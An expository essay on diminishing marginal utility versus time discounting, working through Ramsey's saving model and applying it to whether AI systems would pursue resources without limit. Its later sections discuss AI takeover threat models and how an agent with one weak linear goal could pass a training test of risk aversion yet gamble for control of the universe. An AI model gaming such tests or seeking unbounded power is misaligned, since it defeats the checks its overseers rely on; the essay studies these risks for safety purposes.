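# Diminishing Marginal Utility as a Limit on Goal Pursuit, Apart from Discounting the Future

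## Two reasons an agent may stop wanting more

Diminishing marginal utility means that each additional unit of something tends to matter less than the one before. *Diminishing Marginal Value* (Horowitz, List and McConnell, 2004) gives the example of a hungry person who would pay less for a second sandwich than for the first. The economists who built the modern theory of demand in the 1870s, including William Stanley Jevons and Léon Walras, treated the idea as common sense.

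People rarely pursue money, influence or any other goal without limit, and diminishing marginal utility may explain why: each further gain matters less to them, until more is no longer worth pursuing. A rival explanation is that the rewards of going on would mostly arrive years or decades later, and people give the distant future little weight. If the future came to matter to them as much as the present, they would still stop under the first explanation but keep going under the second.

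The two reasons can be hard to tell apart, as the case of a farming family in Mason County, Kentucky, shows. Gioino (2026), in *Meet the 82-year-old Kentucky grandma who turned down $26 million*, reports that an unnamed AI company wanted the family's land for a data centre. It offered 82-year-old Ida Huddleston about $60,000 an acre for 71 acres, and her 54-year-old daughter, Delsia Bare, $48,000 an acre for 463 acres. Farmland in the county sells for roughly $6,000 an acre. Both women refused. "I don't want your money, I don't need your money," Huddleston told the broadcaster LEX 18.

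If we take Huddleston at her word, she has enough, and another $4 million would add little. But she could hardly spend the money quickly, and much of the good it might do would come in years she may not live to see. Someone who gave those years no weight might also be indifferent to the offer. This second explanation fits her daughter less well. It also has to account for the terms of the offer, which was cash now for land that yields its benefits slowly. An impatient person should like that trade. There are other motives in the story too. Both women love the place, Huddleston calls the offer a scam, and Bare was briefly under contract to sell before pulling out. We can't separate all these motives from one refusal, so it helps to state the two explanations exactly.

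### How much one more unit adds

Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own preferences. Marginal utility is how much better one more unit of something makes the outcome. A value is linear if each further unit adds as much as the first, and concave if each further unit adds less than the one before. A value is bounded if its total can never pass some ceiling, whether or not the agent can reach it. A value is satiable if it has a satiation point, a reachable level beyond which more adds nothing.

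The table shows the total value of four different holdings under each shape. The first unit is worth 1 in every row.

| Shape of the value | 1 unit | 4 units | 100 units | 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Concave, no ceiling (square root) | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| Concave, with a ceiling of 2 that it never reaches | 1 | 1.6 | 1.98 | 1.9998 |
| Concave, with a satiation point at 4 units | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

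A concern is saturating if its value levels off towards a ceiling, as in the last two rows. The square root is not saturating, because its total grows without limit even though each gain is smaller than the last.

That difference matters a good deal under risk. Suppose an agent holds 100 units and can stake them on a coin toss that pays 10,000 units or leaves it with nothing. The linear agent accepts, since it values the toss at 5,000 and its current holding at 100. The square-root agent also accepts, since its values are 50 and 10. The agent with the ceiling of 2 refuses, since the toss is worth about 1 and it already has 1.98. No larger prize would change its choice, because even a 50% chance of reaching the ceiling is worth only 1. So concavity alone does not rule out large gambles, because a big enough prize will always tempt an agent whose value has no ceiling.

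Economists use curvature, written η, to measure how fast marginal utility falls as consumption rises. It is the percentage fall in marginal utility when consumption rises by one per cent. If value rises linearly with consumption, η is zero, and if value is the square root of consumption, η is one half. When η is 1, doubling consumption halves the value a further unit adds, and when η is 2, doubling consumption cuts it to a quarter. If η is the same at every level of consumption, total value has a ceiling only when η is above 1.

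The things people care about need not all have diminishing marginal value. Horowitz and colleagues discuss American policies that value things differently. Federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis assign the same value to a statistical life whatever the population's death rate, so the value of saving lives is linear. The Wilderness Act bans roads in designated areas that have none, while areas with many roads face far fewer restrictions on new ones, so the law in effect places a rising value on each step towards pristine land. The three economists admit that it is hard to know whether such rules express what citizens want or merely suit administrators.

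### What a utility curve leaves out

Researchers usually infer an agent's utility curve from its choices between gambles. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal to train AI systems so that resources have diminishing marginal utility for them, uses the formula u(w) = 1 − e^(−aw), where w is wealth in dollars and a sets how quickly utility levels off. If a is 0.01, a certain $40 has a utility of 0.330, and an even chance of $100 or nothing has an expected utility of 0.316. The agent therefore takes the $40, although the gamble pays $50 on average.

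The curve represents only choices of that sort. If every number on it were multiplied by a thousand, the agent would still make the same choices, so the height of the curve cannot measure how keenly the agent feels about money or how hard it would work to get some. Economists have long known this. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, note that Paul Samuelson, who gave economics its standard model of choice over time in 1937, disavowed any connection between utility in his sense and welfare.

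A want can be both strong and satiable. A diver whose gear fails will fight to reach the surface, yet almost nobody with enough air to breathe stockpiles canisters of oxygen. This example comes from *Can the AI be satisfied*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book warning against building superintelligent AI. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* uses hunger in the same way, since food satisfies it cheaply but almost anyone would lie, cheat or steal if that were the only way to eat. A want can also be weak and insatiable. A collector with a mild, linear taste for stamps would never have enough of them, but might not cross the street for one. So diminishing marginal utility doesn't imply laziness. *Risk-Averse AIs* similarly observes that people are typically risk-averse about resources and still do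 useful work for pay.

Researchers can also detect concavity without using gambles. At a sports-card show, Horowitz and colleagues gave some visitors one ticket stub from a famous baseball game and others three, then let each of them swap one stub for a stub from a famous football game. Nine of the 40 people with one stub made the swap, compared with 31 of the 40 with three. The choice involved no chance or delay, so neither nervousness about risk nor impatience can explain the difference. Ticket stubs are an easy case, though, because a third identical one is close to useless. Money can buy whatever its owner still lacks, so its value probably levels off more slowly.

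### Caring less about later

Pure time discounting means giving a benefit less weight only because it comes later. The rate, written ρ, is so much a year. In Samuelson's model, as Frederick and colleagues set it out, an agent at time t ranks plans by the sum

U = Σ [1/(1 + ρ)]^k · u(c at time t + k),

where c is consumption and k counts the years from now. At a ρ of 3 per cent, a benefit a hundred years away counts for about 5 per cent of the same benefit today. At ρ = 0 it counts in full, and the agent is fully patient. Diminishing marginal utility belongs to u and impatience to ρ, and either can change while the other stays put.

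Diminishing marginal utility and discounting the future can be hard to tell apart in behaviour. Someone who expects to be much richer next year has a good reason to prefer an extra $100 today even if her pure discount rate, ρ, is zero, because the money will add less once she is rich. Irving Fisher recognised this in 1930. In his analysis, pure impatience appears in the rate at which a person would trade this year's consumption for next year's when she has the same amount in both.

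People whose lives are short or dangerous can also seem impatient when they are not. The Scottish economist John Rae wrote in 1834 that "sailors and soldiers are prodigals", and attributed this to the hazards of their work. A sailor may care about his old age as much as anyone but doubt that he will reach it. Uncertainty has a similar effect on people who are in no danger. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, compares dinner tonight at a favourite restaurant with a voucher for the same dinner in a year. By then the restaurant may have closed or the diner's tastes may have changed, so the voucher is worth less even to someone with no bias towards the present.

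Weak foresight is the hardest of these to tell from real impatience. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, model agents who are perfectly patient but can form only noisy estimates of what future rewards are worth, with more noise for more distant rewards. A sensible agent trusts a noisier estimate less and relies more on what such rewards are usually worth, so its choices respond less to the true value of a reward the further away it is. If the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay t, and rewards of that kind are worth about zero on average, the agent acts as if it multiplied future value by 1/(1 + αt), where α is the ratio of the noise variance over one period to the variance of the rewards' true values. If α is 0.1, the agent gives a reward ten periods away half its proper weight.

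The two economists cite an experiment on monkeys that fits this rather well. In an abstract choice task on a computer, the animals behaved as if delayed rewards lost 10 per cent of their value every second, but they showed very little discounting in a foraging task with the same timing. They seem to have understood the foraging task but not the abstract one, since it would be odd if they cared about the next minute in only one of them. *Measuring Time Preferences*, a later review in the Journal of Economic Literature, likewise warns that people's choices between earlier and later money depend partly on things other than time preference.

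### Three signs and four kinds of agent

An agent is maximiser-like if it does one or more of three things: acquires without stopping, takes large gambles for more, or puts all its spare resources into one end. A linear value tends to produce all three, but other values may produce only some of them. The agent whose value approaches 2 in the table would still take a free ten-thousandth unit, since it adds a little value, but would refuse the coin toss. People's refusal of big gambles is therefore little evidence about whether they would ever stop accumulating. Similarly, a miser who hoards for decades and never risks a penny shows only the first sign. A person with concave tastes for music and travel spends her spare money on travel once she has plenty of music, while someone with linear tastes for both would spend it all on whichever gave more value per pound.

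An agent's utility can be saturating or linear, and the agent can be patient or impatient, which gives four kinds of agent. An impatient agent with saturating utility takes what it needs soon and leaves the rest alone. An impatient agent with linear utility has no interest in projects that take a century, but it always wants more today, and it would stake everything on a gamble with good odds and an immediate prize. Impatience therefore restrains only slow accumulation and gives no protection when great wealth or power is available quickly.

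An agent that doesn't discount the future and values each additional unit as much as the last is the open-ended maximiser described in textbooks. It will also put off using what it has if one unit can grow into two, because two units are worth twice as much to it no matter when they arrive.

An agent that cares about the future as much as the present can still stop wanting more if its wants saturate. Suppose it wants 100 units a year for ever and has no use for more in any year. At a safe return of 2 per cent, a fund of 5,000 units supplies that indefinitely, so another unit adds nothing. But if the agent's yearly satisfaction approaches a ceiling without reaching it, a bigger fund always helps a little. And if the fund might be lost, protecting it could take far more than 5,000 units. Frank Ramsey's 1928 saving model, which sets ρ to zero, covers the case without risk.

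### Why the question came up in AI alignment

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend them to have. Much of the worry in the field is about systems that would gather resources without limit. Humans are the obvious comparison, since they are intelligent and mostly don't do this. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, draws on the impatience explanation. Wanting to remake the universe requires placing a high value on very distant outcomes. A person who cares most about winning the timed chess game in front of her should not spend that time raising money to invest in better chess. Grace observes that people have goals years ahead but rarely a hundred years ahead, so there may be limited demand for AI systems with very long-term goals. *Risk-Averse AIs* favours the other explanation, attributing much of the human reluctance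 to attempt world takeover to the diminishing marginal utility of resources.

Whether an agent stops wanting more because it discounts the future or because its wants saturate affects what we should expect from more capable agents. If only impatience bounds human goals, longer lives or better planning could make those goals open-ended. In Gabaix and Laibson's model, more intelligent agents discount less even though their preferences are the same. A limit that came from weak foresight would therefore weaken as the agent's planning improved, but a limit that came from saturation need not, because seeing the future more clearly doesn't make an agent want more of what it already has enough of.

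People interested in extending human life have had a similar argument about whether humans plan only a few years ahead because they live for only eighty or so, or because of a bias that would persist in someone who lived for centuries. Lifespan seems to be only part of the explanation, since a thirty-year-old can expect to live another fifty years, but most people struggle to follow any plan for more than about ten. Poor prediction may explain more. Hardly anyone in 1909 could have planned sensibly for 2009, and when forecasts are that bad, even a fully patient person does well to wait for more information before committing to anything.

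Human restraint may also reflect neither satisfied wants nor impatience. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, considers an easygoing friend who doesn't seem to want to run the world, and points out that nobody has ever offered him the universe. People may not form preferences about things so far out of reach. This is a fair objection to drawing conclusions from the modest habits of people with modest means. It has less force against Huddleston and Bare, who had a real offer, although much larger sums than $26 million are possible.

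## A saving model with no discounting

Frank Ramsey's *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) gave the first exact account of an agent that cares fully about the future but whose wants can be satisfied. Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. He imagined a community that lives forever, with a constant population and unchanging tastes, and gave each year's enjoyment the same weight, however distant. He thought that discounting later enjoyments was "ethically indefensible" and came only from a weak imagination.

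### Bliss and the saving rule

If enjoyment at every time gets equal weight and the future never ends, total enjoyment is infinite under almost any decent plan, so we can't rank plans by their totals. Ramsey supposed that there is a highest rate of enjoyment the community could ever obtain, which he called Bliss. He took the best plan to be the one with the smallest total shortfall from Bliss over all time. That total is finite if the community reaches Bliss or approaches it fast enough.

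Ramsey ruled out enjoyment that grows without limit because he thought economic causes alone could never produce it. He didn't argue the point at length, though a good deal depends on it. He also used "Bliss" rather broadly. A community might be at Bliss because its people have all the enjoyment they are capable of, or because more capital no longer brings more income or leisure. He used the same word for a limit that enjoyment approaches but never reaches. Bliss can therefore be either a satiation point or a ceiling, and patient agents behave very differently in the two cases.

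The rule itself is short:

saving × marginal utility of consumption = Bliss − present enjoyment.

John Maynard Keynes, Ramsey's colleague at Cambridge, showed him a quick way to prove it. Suppose a family saves £300 a year and considers spending one pound more. It would gain the marginal utility of consumption from that pound. But it would then save only £299, so a year's progress would take about 1/300 of a year longer, and the family would reach every later stage about a day late. Over the whole future, it would have 1/300 of a year less at Bliss and 1/300 of a year more at its present level, so it would lose 1/300 of its present shortfall from Bliss. If the family has chosen well, the gain equals this loss, and multiplying both by 300 gives the rule.

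Ramsey made up a table of utilities to show how much saving this implies.

| Family income a year | Total utility |
|---|---|
| £150 | 2 |
| £200 | 3 |
| £300 | 4 |
| £500 | 5 |
| £1,000 | 6 |
| £2,000 | 7 |
| £5,000 | 8 (Bliss) |

A family with £500 should save about £300 and live on £200. At £200 its enjoyment is 3, which is 5 short of Bliss. Spending another pound would add about a sixtieth of a unit of enjoyment, and the 300 pounds saved multiplied by a sixtieth equals that shortfall of 5. Ramsey admitted that this was far more saving than anyone would normally suggest.

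The rule doesn't include the rate of interest, which Ramsey found paradoxical. Keynes's argument helps to explain why. A higher rate brings Bliss closer, but a day's delay in reaching it adds one day's shortfall, whether getting there takes thirty years or three hundred.

A patient saver still discounts money. Someone who can lend at 4 per cent should be equally pleased with $100 now and $104 in a year, since she can turn the first into the second. Her discount rate for money is 4 per cent, whatever her discount rate for utility. Ramsey distinguished the two rates, so a woman who takes $100 today over $103 next year may not be impatient.

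### Three ways to save from $3 million

Suppose an agent has $3 million, earns a safe 4 per cent a year on it, compounded continuously, and has no other income. Its income starts at $120,000 a year. The agent lives for ever, and ρ is zero. How much it saves depends on the shape of its utility function.

If utility is linear, a dollar spent today adds one unit of utility, while a dollar left to grow for a century becomes about $55 and adds 55 units. Whatever date the agent picks to begin spending, a later date would be better, but waiting forever yields nothing, which is the worst result. There is therefore no best plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) explains a test that economists have used since 1965 to compare endless plans. One plan beats another if, after some point, its running total of utility is at least as high at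 every date. By this test, any plan the linear agent might adopt is eventually overtaken by a more patient one.

Now let η be 2 at every level of spending. If c is a year's spending, the utility function −1/c has this property. It rises towards zero without getting there, so zero is Bliss. The shortfall is 1/c and marginal utility is 1/c². Ramsey's rule becomes

saving × 1/c² = 1/c,

and so saving equals c. The agent saves exactly as much as it spends, which is half its income.

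In the first year the agent spends $60,000 and saves $60,000, so its fund grows by 2 per cent. A year later its fund, income and spending are all 2 per cent larger, and it again saves half its income. The fund reaches $22 million after a century and about $66 billion after five centuries. The agent is still saving half its income at that point, although it has closed more than 99.99 per cent of the gap between its original enjoyment and Bliss.

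The agent keeps saving even when it is close to its ceiling, because diminishing marginal utility reduces what it gives up by saving as well as what it gains. In year 500, both the benefit of an extra dollar of future spending and the loss from forgoing a dollar now are almost nothing. Its choice depends on the ratio between the two, which never changes, because the value of a further dollar falls by 4 per cent each year and the 4 per cent return makes up for it.

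The same steps work for any constant η above 1. The agent saves the share 1/η of its income, as Ramsey found, and its fund grows by 4/η per cent a year. If η is 4, it saves a quarter and has $445 million after 500 years. If η is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling and the formula gives a saving share of 100 per cent or more. The agent then has no best plan. This is true of the linear agent and of the square-root agent, whose η is one half.

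Finally, suppose the agent has a satiation point at $200,000 a year. The simplest version is quadratic. Let d be the difference between $200,000 and what the agent spends, and let the shortfall from Bliss be d². Marginal utility is then 2d, and Ramsey's rule becomes

saving × 2d = d²,

so saving is d/2. Income is spending plus saving, or ($200,000 − d) + d/2, which comes to $200,000 − d/2. The agent therefore saves $200,000 minus its income. (This works only for incomes above $100,000, since below that the formula makes spending negative.)

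At first this agent saves $80,000 of its $120,000 income and spends $40,000, while the agent with an η of 2 spends $60,000. But its saving shrinks as its income rises. A fund of $5 million yields $200,000 a year at 4 per cent, and the gap between the agent's fund and $5 million narrows by 4 per cent a year. The fund reaches $4.7 million after fifty years and $4.96 million after a hundred, but never passes $5 million. After ten years both agents have about $3.7 million, so someone who had watched them only until then could not tell which would level off and which would end up with billions.

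Concavity slows a patient agent's accumulation, and a satiation point stops it if the agent can reach that point. A ceiling that the agent can only approach doesn't stop it, but the way utility approaches the ceiling greatly affects how much the agent accumulates. *Risk-Averse AIs* uses an exponential formula for wealth, which becomes u(c) = 1 − e^(−ac) when applied to a year's spending. The shortfall from the ceiling is e^(−ac) and marginal utility is a times that. Saving is the shortfall divided by marginal utility, so it is 1/a at every level of income. If 1/a is $60,000, the agent adds $60,000 to its fund every year forever, but has only $33 million after 500 years.

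### Adding impatience

An agent that discounts the future at rate ρ can still shift a dollar of spending from one year to the next. It earns r by doing so, but counts the resulting utility for ρ less. It has chosen well only if no such shift would help, and that requires marginal utility to fall over time at the rate r − ρ. When η is constant, each 1 per cent rise in spending lowers marginal utility by η per cent. So

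growth of spending = (r − ρ)/η.

Economists call this the Ramsey Rule. When ρ equals r, growth is zero whatever the curvature. An agent with a ρ of 4 per cent spends its $120,000 a year and keeps its $3 million. When ρ is above r, the agent spends down its fund, and Ramsey concluded that its consumption would fall towards bare subsistence. Curvature affects how fast an agent in this model accumulates, but not whether it does.

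The table gives the size of the fund in millions of dollars, with a return of 4 per cent throughout.

| Utility | ρ | Start | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| η of 2 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 8.2 | 22 | 66,000 |
| η of 4 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.9 | 8.2 | 445 |
| Exponential, 1/a = $60,000 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 33 |
| Satiation point at $200,000 a year | 0 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
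| η of 2 | 2% | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.9 | 8.2 | 445 |
| η of 2 | 4% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| η of 2 | 5% | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The patient agent with an η of 4 and the agent with an η of 2 and a ρ of 2 per cent both save a quarter of their income and have the same fund at every date. Ramsey showed that, as long as ρ is below r, discounting the future has the same effect on saving as making marginal utility fall more steeply at high incomes. We therefore can't tell from an agent's saving rate whether it saves less because it discounts the future or because its marginal utility falls more steeply.

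A change in the return would distinguish the two agents. If it rose from 4 to 8 per cent, the patient agent would still save a quarter of its income, because the share saved does not depend on the return when ρ is zero. The impatient agent would raise its share to 37.5 per cent.

If the agent with the satiation point is mildly impatient, with a ρ of 2 per cent, it still heads for $5 million, but the gap narrows by 2 per cent a year instead of 4. Impatience changes where this agent ends up only if ρ is at least as high as the return.

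One agent with $3 million doesn't affect the return it earns, but as a nation keeps adding machines and buildings, each addition yields less. In his Nobel lecture, *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, Koopmans (1975) described how, if ρ is positive, capital settles at the level where its return equals ρ, whether the nation starts above or below that level. By the same reasoning, a fully patient nation would keep saving until more capital added nothing to output. It would stop then because it had no productive use for further savings, though its people might still want more. We therefore can't infer that a patient agent has enough just because it has stopped accumulating.

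Ramsey ended his paper with a society in which some families are more patient than others. In the long run, families with a discount rate ρ below the rate of interest enjoy Bliss, and the rest live at the subsistence level. He assumed that a finite income is enough for Bliss, since otherwise the patient families would keep enlarging their share. Attanasio notes in *Frank Ramsey's A Mathematical Theory of Saving* that economists returned to this idea seventy years later, when they tried to reproduce American wealth inequality by giving people in their models different degrees of patience. If the idea is right, large old fortunes will tend to belong to unusually patient owners, and most people's impatience will do little to limit what those owners accumulate.

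### Wars, heirs and new wants

Ramsey thought his most serious omission was the chance that wars and earthquakes would destroy people's savings. He noted that assuming a low rate of interest can't account for this risk, because a disaster destroys the principal as well as the interest. The $5 million in the example is enough only because the return is safe, and a risk of loss is a reason to hold more.

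A danger to the agent itself leads it to save less instead, as with the sailors whom John Rae called prodigals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a community's yearly chance of extinction enters the sum just as a discount rate would. If the chance is 1 per cent a year and nothing can reduce it, a fully patient agent will save as though its ρ were 1 per cent.

The assumption of an endless life also matters. Ramsey considered a man who lives for a known number of years and means to leave his heirs a fixed sum. This man saves less than an immortal would, and if his life is long enough, he builds up a fund at first and later spends it down. He stops accumulating even without impatience or a satiation point, because he has a limited number of years in which to enjoy the money. This may explain a good part of ordinary human restraint, but it would not restrain a foundation,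 a state, or a parent who cares about her descendants as much as herself.

Fixed wants are perhaps the least realistic of the assumptions. Ramsey recognised that inventions might raise the level of Bliss, and that people would then be glad to have saved beforehand. He also saw that inventions make income easier to earn, which is a reason to save less. If the agent with the satiation point acquires a single new want and now needs $300,000 a year, it saves until it has $7.5 million and then stops. But if new wants kept raising its satiation point by 1 per cent a year, the fund needed to support it would have to grow at the same rate for ever. The agent would then accumulate as persistently as the agent with an η of 4, although at any given moment it would regard a definite sum as enough.

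Finally, the agent must be able to make its resources grow. The encyclopedia gives an example, attributed to the mathematician David Gale, in which an endless succession of people share a cake that never spoils or grows. With concave utility, the ideal is an equal slice for everyone. But dividing a finite cake equally among infinitely many people leaves each with nothing, which is the worst possible division. So even an agent with strongly diminishing marginal utility may have no best plan if it is fully patient and its wealth earns nothing.

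### The burden on the first savers

Many economists see the amount of saving in Ramsey's model as a reason to reject zero discounting. HET Website's *The Ramsey Exercise* explains that a society can reach Bliss sooner only if its first few generations consume less. Koopmans thought it was a mistake to choose the discount rate by moral principle alone, because most people will want to know what a principle would require them to do before they accept it.

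Koopmans had earlier studied an economy with a growing population in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* (1965). He found that if the planner looked at welfare per head, zero was the lowest discount rate at which a best path existed. If the planner instead counted every person equally and the population grew for ever, a best path required positive discounting. He concluded that an open-ended future "imposes mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought".

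Later proofs made the difficulty more general. Suppose we want to score every endless stream of well-being so that similar streams get similar scores, and a stream that is better for one generation and worse for none scores higher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that any scoring system with both properties must discount later generations. Ramsey's method avoids this result only because it doesn't rank every pair of streams. Two streams that stay well below Bliss forever both have an infinite shortfall, so the method can't rank them, even if everyone is better off in one.

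Kenneth Arrow put the objection in a simpler form in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* (1995). In his example, only the first generation can invest, and each unit it gives up yields a small benefit to every later generation for ever. Without discounting, the endless gains outweigh any finite loss, so whatever the first generation gives up, short of everything, it ought to give up more. Arrow found this unacceptable, and he also rejected the very high saving that the model requires in less extreme cases. He cited estimates that put η at 1.5 or less. The share 1/η is then at least two-thirds of income, which he called an "incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation". He tentatively proposed a ρ of about 1 per cent.

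Even with that remedy, the formula has people save half their income when the return is 4 per cent, η is 1.5 and ρ is 1 per cent. An η of 4 with no discounting lowers the share to a quarter. An agent that wants no more than $200,000 a year and already has $5 million saves nothing. Someone who finds Arrow's two-thirds absurd can therefore reject the estimate of η, or the assumption that η is the same at every income, and leave ρ at zero.

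The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the formula to values three economists used in work on climate change, with a return of 5 per cent. William Cline's values (η of 1.5, ρ of zero) imply saving 67 per cent of income, William Nordhaus's (η of 1, ρ of 3 per cent) imply 40 per cent, and Nicholas Stern's (η of 1, ρ of 0.1 per cent) imply 98 per cent. None of the three proposed that a country should save this much. But the calculation shows that an agent with an η of 1 that barely discounts the future would behave much like a maximiser, putting almost all its income into growth.

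Arrow also made a moral argument. He accepted that morality asks us to treat all generations alike, but denied that anyone must comply in full, because people also have obligations to themselves. Suppose each generation gives its own welfare extra weight and treats all later generations equally. No generation controls what the next will do with its inheritance, so each has to guess, and saving becomes a game between them. Arrow noted that the result looks much as it would if everyone discounted the future at a constant rate, though nobody does. Mogensen (2019), in *The only ethical argument for positive δ*, defends the related view that a generation may favour those close to it, rather as people may favour their kin.

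Ramsey seems to have discounted the future himself, despite his principle. He told a Cambridge discussion society that the world would one day cool and everything would die, but that the present value of this "at compound interest is almost nothing". Arrow took the remark to mean that Ramsey accepted discounting when he was in a less moral mood. Dasgupta (2023), in *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, prefers the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that Ramsey was describing his personal discount rate in the talk and a public one in the paper. If so, Ramsey didn't contradict himself, because a person can care little about the far future in private life and still think that a government should count it in full.

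The most detailed evidence on what economists now recommend comes from *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018). Of the 627 scholars contacted, all of whom had published on discounting, 185 replied with numbers. An earlier survey had asked only for an overall discount rate, which combines impatience with the expectation that people will be richer later. *Discounting Disentangled* asked for ρ and η separately, as advice to an international organisation evaluating public projects that affect later generations.

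| | Mean | Median | Most common answer | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ (per cent a year) | 1.10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 8 |
| η | 1.35 | 1 | 1 | 0 to 5 |

Ramsey's position on ρ is therefore still the most popular single answer, but there was no consensus, and only 38 per cent of the experts put ρ between 0 and 0.1 per cent. They agreed more about the overall rate, with 92 per cent comfortable with a figure somewhere between 1 and 3 per cent. Most did not get their own figure for the overall rate by putting their other answers into the simple Ramsey Rule, and many thought the rule neglected uncertainty or the growing scarcity of natural goods.

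An agent that took the median values literally would keep accumulating. With an η of 1, a ρ of 0.5 per cent and a return of 4 per cent, it would save seven-eighths of its income, and its fund would grow by 3.5 per cent a year. If it instead combined the two most common answers, a ρ of zero and an η of 1, it would have no best plan.

These figures are advice to a public body, not a description of human wants. The experts may have based their values of η on different considerations, such as inequality between generations or aversion to risk. The survey also asked for a single value of η, so an expert who believed that people's wants run out at some level of income could say so only in the comments box.

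## One unsatisfied goal among many satisfied ones

So far each agent has had a single want, but real agents have many, and some may be satisfiable while others aren't. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the diver's want for oxygen, which can be satisfied, with a wish to improve the world, which they think cannot. They argue that someone with both is insatiable overall, because once she can breathe, she will still take any easy chance to improve the world.

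They expect the same of an advanced AI with many goals. Even if the output of one nuclear power plant satisfied nearly all of them, a single goal that could never be fully satisfied would still give the AI a use for everything else in the universe. They think a goal it could never be certain of having achieved would have the same effect.

### A weak goal that gets nearly everything

A small example shows how this works. An agent has 1,000 units of resources and divides them between two goals, x and y. Its utility is

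U = 100(1 − e^(−x)) + 0.001y.

The first goal saturates, with a ceiling of 100, and the second is linear and very weak. At the start, a small increase in x is worth 100,000 times as much as an equal increase in y.

The agent spends on x until another unit would add only 0.001 points of utility, the same as a unit spent on y. This happens when 100e^(−x) = 0.001, at x of about 11.5. The other 988.5 units, 98.8 per cent of the total, go to y. Anyone who looked at the agent's spending would think it was maximising y, although y provides less than 1 of its 101 points of utility.

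Making the linear goal weaker barely changes this. If each unit of y added only a millionth of a point, x would get 18.4 units and y would still get 98 per cent. But an agent with fewer than 11.5 units would spend nothing on y, and an observer could not tell from its behaviour that it had the second goal.

The number of saturating goals matters too. A hundred goals like x would use about 1,150 units before y got any, so an agent with 1,000 units would give y nothing. One unsatisfied goal therefore gets most of the resources only when they are large compared with the amount needed to satisfy all the other goals. Assuming resources that large is fair for the universe, which Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, but much less so for a household.

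### How the same agent gambles

The agent can now exchange its 1,000 units for an even chance of W units or nothing. It has about 101 points of utility and would have none if it lost, so winning would have to bring about 202 points to make the bet worthwhile. The saturating goal can supply only 100 of them, so y must supply the other 102, which takes a prize of about 102,000 units. A purely linear agent would accept any prize above 2,000 units. An agent that cared only about x would refuse every prize, because half of 100 points is less than it already has.

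The table gives the prize above which each agent would stake its 1,000 units.

| Chance of losing everything | Linear agent | Mixed agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,010 | 2,020 |
| 10% | 1,111 | 12,221 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 101,987 |
| 90% | 10,000 | 909,887 |

The mixed agent therefore uses resources as a maximiser would, but is cautious about gambles until the stakes become very large. How large depends heavily on the strength of the linear goal. If y were a thousand times weaker, the agent would need a prize of about 100 million units to accept an even bet.

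The agent is cautious only about the 11.5 units it needs for x. If it were guaranteed to keep 12 units, it would gamble the rest on the same terms as the linear agent. Wealth also brings its terms close to the linear agent's. With a million units, it would stake them all on an even chance of 2.1 million, while the linear agent would require just over 2 million.

This makes it harder to test whether an AI is cautious. *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests training AIs on gambles with prizes below $1,000 and then testing them with prizes of up to $100,000. If one unit is a dollar, a mixed agent with no other money would choose a certain $1,000 over an even chance of $100,000. It would pass the test but take the gamble if the prize were $102,000. The paper also proposes that trainers vary how much money the AI starts with, which would help a good deal. With $12 in reserve, this agent would choose an even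 chance of anything over $2,000 instead of the certain $1,000, and the testers would notice.

The same proposal considers but rejects paying AIs in "points", a score that people control. An AI might be cautious about points but also value paperclips, the field's standard example of a worthless goal, in a nearly linear way. Points would then correspond to x and paperclips to y. Fear of losing its points would keep the AI from small acts of rebellion, but probably not from trying to take control of the universe if it had a reasonable chance of succeeding.

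Redwood Research recommends satisfying an AI's preferences when doing so takes few resources, as long as nobody catches the AI behaving dangerously. This should work up to a point with a mixed agent, since it gives the agent something to lose. The recommendation applies only if satisfying the AI doesn't substantially risk giving it more ambitious aims.

### Values that a modest amount can satisfy

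Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, similarly distinguishes values that are "resource-satiable" from those that are not. He thinks at least some human values are highly resource-satiable, meaning that limited resources would largely fulfil them. By contrast, he writes, "Aggregative consequentialist theories, such as hedonistic utilitarianism, are not resource-satiable." On such a theory, one more happy mind adds the same value whether 10 or 10 billion already exist. Bostrom's term is looser than "satiable" as defined earlier, because it also covers values that approach their ceiling without reaching it.

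Bostrom suggests that if human values are resource-satiable and an AI controls astronomical resources, whether the AI gives those values any weight may matter more than whether it gives them all the weight. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) apply the idea to governments in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. They calculate that if the world economy were 50 to 75 times larger, 5 per cent of its output could pay everyone $40,000 a year. Whether an extremely rich state gives the world's poor 0.1 per cent of its income or nothing could make an enormous difference, while whether it gives 1 or 10 per cent might hardly matter. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity".

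The mixed agent almost fully satisfies its saturating goal with about 1 per cent of its budget. If the weight on that goal falls from 100 to 1, the agent still allocates 6.9 units to it, enough to bring it within 0.1 per cent of its ceiling. But if the weight falls to 0.001 or below, the agent allocates nothing to it, however rich the agent becomes, because even the first unit would do at least as much good spent on y.

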